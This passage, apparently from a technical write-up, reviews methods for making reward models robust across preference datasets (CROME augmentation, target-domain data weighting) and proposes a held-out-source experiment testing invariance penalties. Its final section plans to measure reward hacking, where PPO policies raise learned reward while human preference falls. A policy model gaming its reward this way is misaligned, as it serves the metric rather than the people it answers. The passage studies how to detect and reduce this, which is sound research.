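Srivastava and colleagues describe the variation between training runs as low, and two of their tables allow a rough check. With ordinary training, a Gemma-2-9B reward model trained to compare two responses directly scored 81.2 in one and 80.6 in the other. The tables differ in which language model wrote CROME's extra pairs, but ordinary training doesn't use those pairs, so the 0.6-point difference probably reflects variation between runs. CROME's gains over ordinary training in the table above, between 6.3 and 8.1 points, are about ten times larger.

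CROME does not meet the condition that every method train on the same pairs, because it also learns from additional examples and from information from Gemini about what makes an answer good. When Gemma-3-27B, a weaker model, replaced Gemini, the gain over ordinary training fell from 6.6 to 4.5 points. With the Bradley–Terry loss on Gemma-2-9B, the safety score rose from 69.3% to 84.1%, which accounted for more than half of the total gain. UltraFeedback mainly covers general instructions, so the new pairs may have helped by adding examples the dataset lacked. Ordinary training on extra pairs labeled by Gemini would be a better baseline for measuring what CROME's rewrites contribute.

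CROME also outperformed RRM on 21 of 23 changes that leave a response's meaning intact, such as paraphrases and irrelevant added text, even though it wasn't trained specifically on these changes. This is evidence that its training makes the reward depend less on wording, but it doesn't show whether training on naturally occurring differences between datasets could have the same effect.

### Weighting the data for a known target

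A developer who knows where the reward model will be used can take a more direct approach. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use a small set of trusted preference pairs from the target domain to decide how much each training pair should count. If $\ell_i$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on training pair $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, the problem is

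$$\min_{w\ge0}L_{\text{target}}\big(\theta(w)\big),$$

where $\theta(w)$ is the model that results from training on $\sum_iw_i\ell_i$. Solving this exactly would take too many training runs, so they adjust the weights during training:

1. Give every pair the same weight.
2. Train for a short segment, typically 5% to 10% of a full run.
3. Differentiate through all the updates in that segment to find how a small change in each pair's weight would have affected the loss on the target pairs.
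4. Raise the weights of pairs that would have reduced this loss, lower the others, and continue with the next segment.

Reweighting individual pairs, unlike reweighting whole sources, can remove a cue that is predictive in every source. In RLCD, the longer response wins 63.1% of the time, so giving 1.71 times as much weight to pairs that the shorter response won would make length useless as a predictor. This is justified only if length is misleading in the target data.

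Driss and colleagues trained mainly on 155,577 human votes from LMArena, with a half-billion-parameter language model. One target domain, STEM, contains 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and code from two other datasets, labeled by qualified annotators or by checks of correctness. Learning the weights reduced the loss from 0.663 to 0.557 on an equally large test set from the same domain. A constant reward gives a loss of 0.693, so unweighted training had learned little that transferred to this domain.

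A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better rankings, because part of the improvement could come from a better reward scale. Driss and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by using the reward model to rank the language models that wrote the responses, a ranking that depends only on their average rewards. They compared these rankings with rankings based on human votes, over nine ways of holding out language models. The median rank correlation was 0.83 with equal weights and 0.95 with weights learned for this purpose. These results don't show accuracy on individual pairs.

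They also mixed sources with different labels. Gemini 3 Flash relabeled some of the LMArena pairs and agreed with the human voters 68% of the time. The target, Expert, consisted of demanding LMArena prompts. Without learned weights, adding 110,000 pairs labeled by Gemini to 45,000 with human labels gave no better test loss than the human labels alone. With learned weights, the mixture did better than either source alone. This shows that pooling with equal weights can waste useful data, but it doesn't show that an invariance penalty would recover it.

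The weighted model has an advantage over the unweighted one because it uses labeled target pairs. In another experiment, Driss and colleagues controlled for this by giving each method the same number of STEM pairs. At every number they tried, using 250 of the pairs to set the weights and training on the rest gave a lower test loss than training on all of them. All methods also used the same 100 pairs to decide when to stop training.

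The weights can overfit the target set. With all the LMArena votes and 3,000 target pairs from Expert, the first few adjustments reduced the test loss, but later ones increased it. Some simpler methods, which estimate the influence of each training pair and keep only the most useful ones, had a related problem. Selecting data with one of them, TracIn, turned response length into a strong spurious cue. When it kept 10% of the LMArena pairs, the shorter response had won in 81% of them, compared with 40% of the full set, and the test loss on STEM rose to 1.74.

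Driss and colleagues contrast IRM with their own approach, data weighting, which adapts the reward model to one known domain. Data weighting is the stronger option when a developer can label a few hundred pairs from that domain. IRM's invariance penalty needs no target labels and would be more useful if the future domain were unknown.

### An experiment that could decide the question

The direct test is to hold out one source, train on the others using either invariance penalties or pooled training, and compare the resulting models on the held-out source. Six helpfulness sources would be suitable: Anthropic's helpfulness data, SHP, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer3, WebGPT and OpenAI's summary comparisons. Each would be held out once. Researchers would first remove prompts that occur in more than one source. All methods would use the same base model, training pairs and number of steps.

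| Model | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Draws pairs in proportion to source size | The usual approach |
| Balanced | Draws equally from each source | Shows the effect of balanced sampling |
| Source-conditioned | Balanced, with the source's name added to half the prompts | Lets the labeling rule differ between sources |
| V-REx, IRMv1, Fishr | Balanced, with a penalty on differences between sources | The methods under test |
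| The same three, with shuffled source labels | Balanced, with the penalty applied to random groups | Shows the effect of regularization alone |

The source-conditioned model gets the source's name in only half its prompts because it would not recognize the test source's name. The shuffled groups are the same sizes as the real sources but have no systematic differences. If a penalty helps as much with shuffled source labels as with real ones, its benefit does not depend on where the pairs came from. Fishr would run with a frozen reward head.

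To tune the models without using the test source, researchers could train on four sources and validate on a fifth. A model trained without WebGPT and SHP can be used for tuning when either is the test source, so researchers would train on 15 combinations instead of 30. With nine models and 20 settings each, this makes 2,700 tuning runs. That many runs would be practical only with a small base model, and researchers should repeat a subset with a larger one. The final comparison would take another 270 runs, with five seeds for each model and test source.

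The number of sources would limit precision more than the number of test pairs. If exactly one of two methods is right on 10% of 2,000 test pairs from each source, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points for one source and 0.3 for the average of six sources. But if the true gain varies between sources with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average gain would have to exceed about 2.1 points to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. Researchers should therefore set the smallest gain they care about in advance and report each source separately.

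Researchers could check whether the penalties work at all in this setup by adding a fixed phrase to responses in a separate set of runs. The phrase would correlate with preference to a different degree in each training source, and the correlation would reverse in the test source. If the penalties fail in these runs, a poor result on the original data is weak evidence about the sources. If they work in these runs but bring no gain on the original data, the sources probably don't differ in the way the penalties require.

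The last stage would measure reward hacking. For each test source, researchers would train policies with PPO using the balanced model, the source-conditioned model and the penalty model that did best in tuning, with three seeds each, for a total of 54 policies. At fixed KL divergences from the starting policy, people who don't know which reward model was used would compare each policy's responses with the starting policy's. The main measure would be how far human preference falls from its peak while the learned reward keeps rising. Researchers should also measure how much of the reward gain remains when they compare responses of equal length.

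| Result | What it would favor |
|---|---|
| Penalties beat the balanced and source-conditioned models on unseen sources, but not with shuffled labels | Invariance across sources |
| Penalties help equally with shuffled labels | Ordinary regularization |
| The balanced model matches the penalties to within the chosen margin, although the penalties remove the planted cue | Pooled training |
| The source-conditioned model does best | Modeling different labeling rules instead of penalizing them |
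| Accuracy is equal, but policies trained with a penalty show less reward hacking | Invariance for use in RLHF, even without better accuracy |

If the penalties do worse than pooled training, the reason could be that the sources label by different rules. Relabeling all the pairs with one judge and repeating the final runs would test this. The labels would explain the earlier result if the penalties then matched pooled training. Otherwise, the penalties would be failing even with a shared labeling rule.
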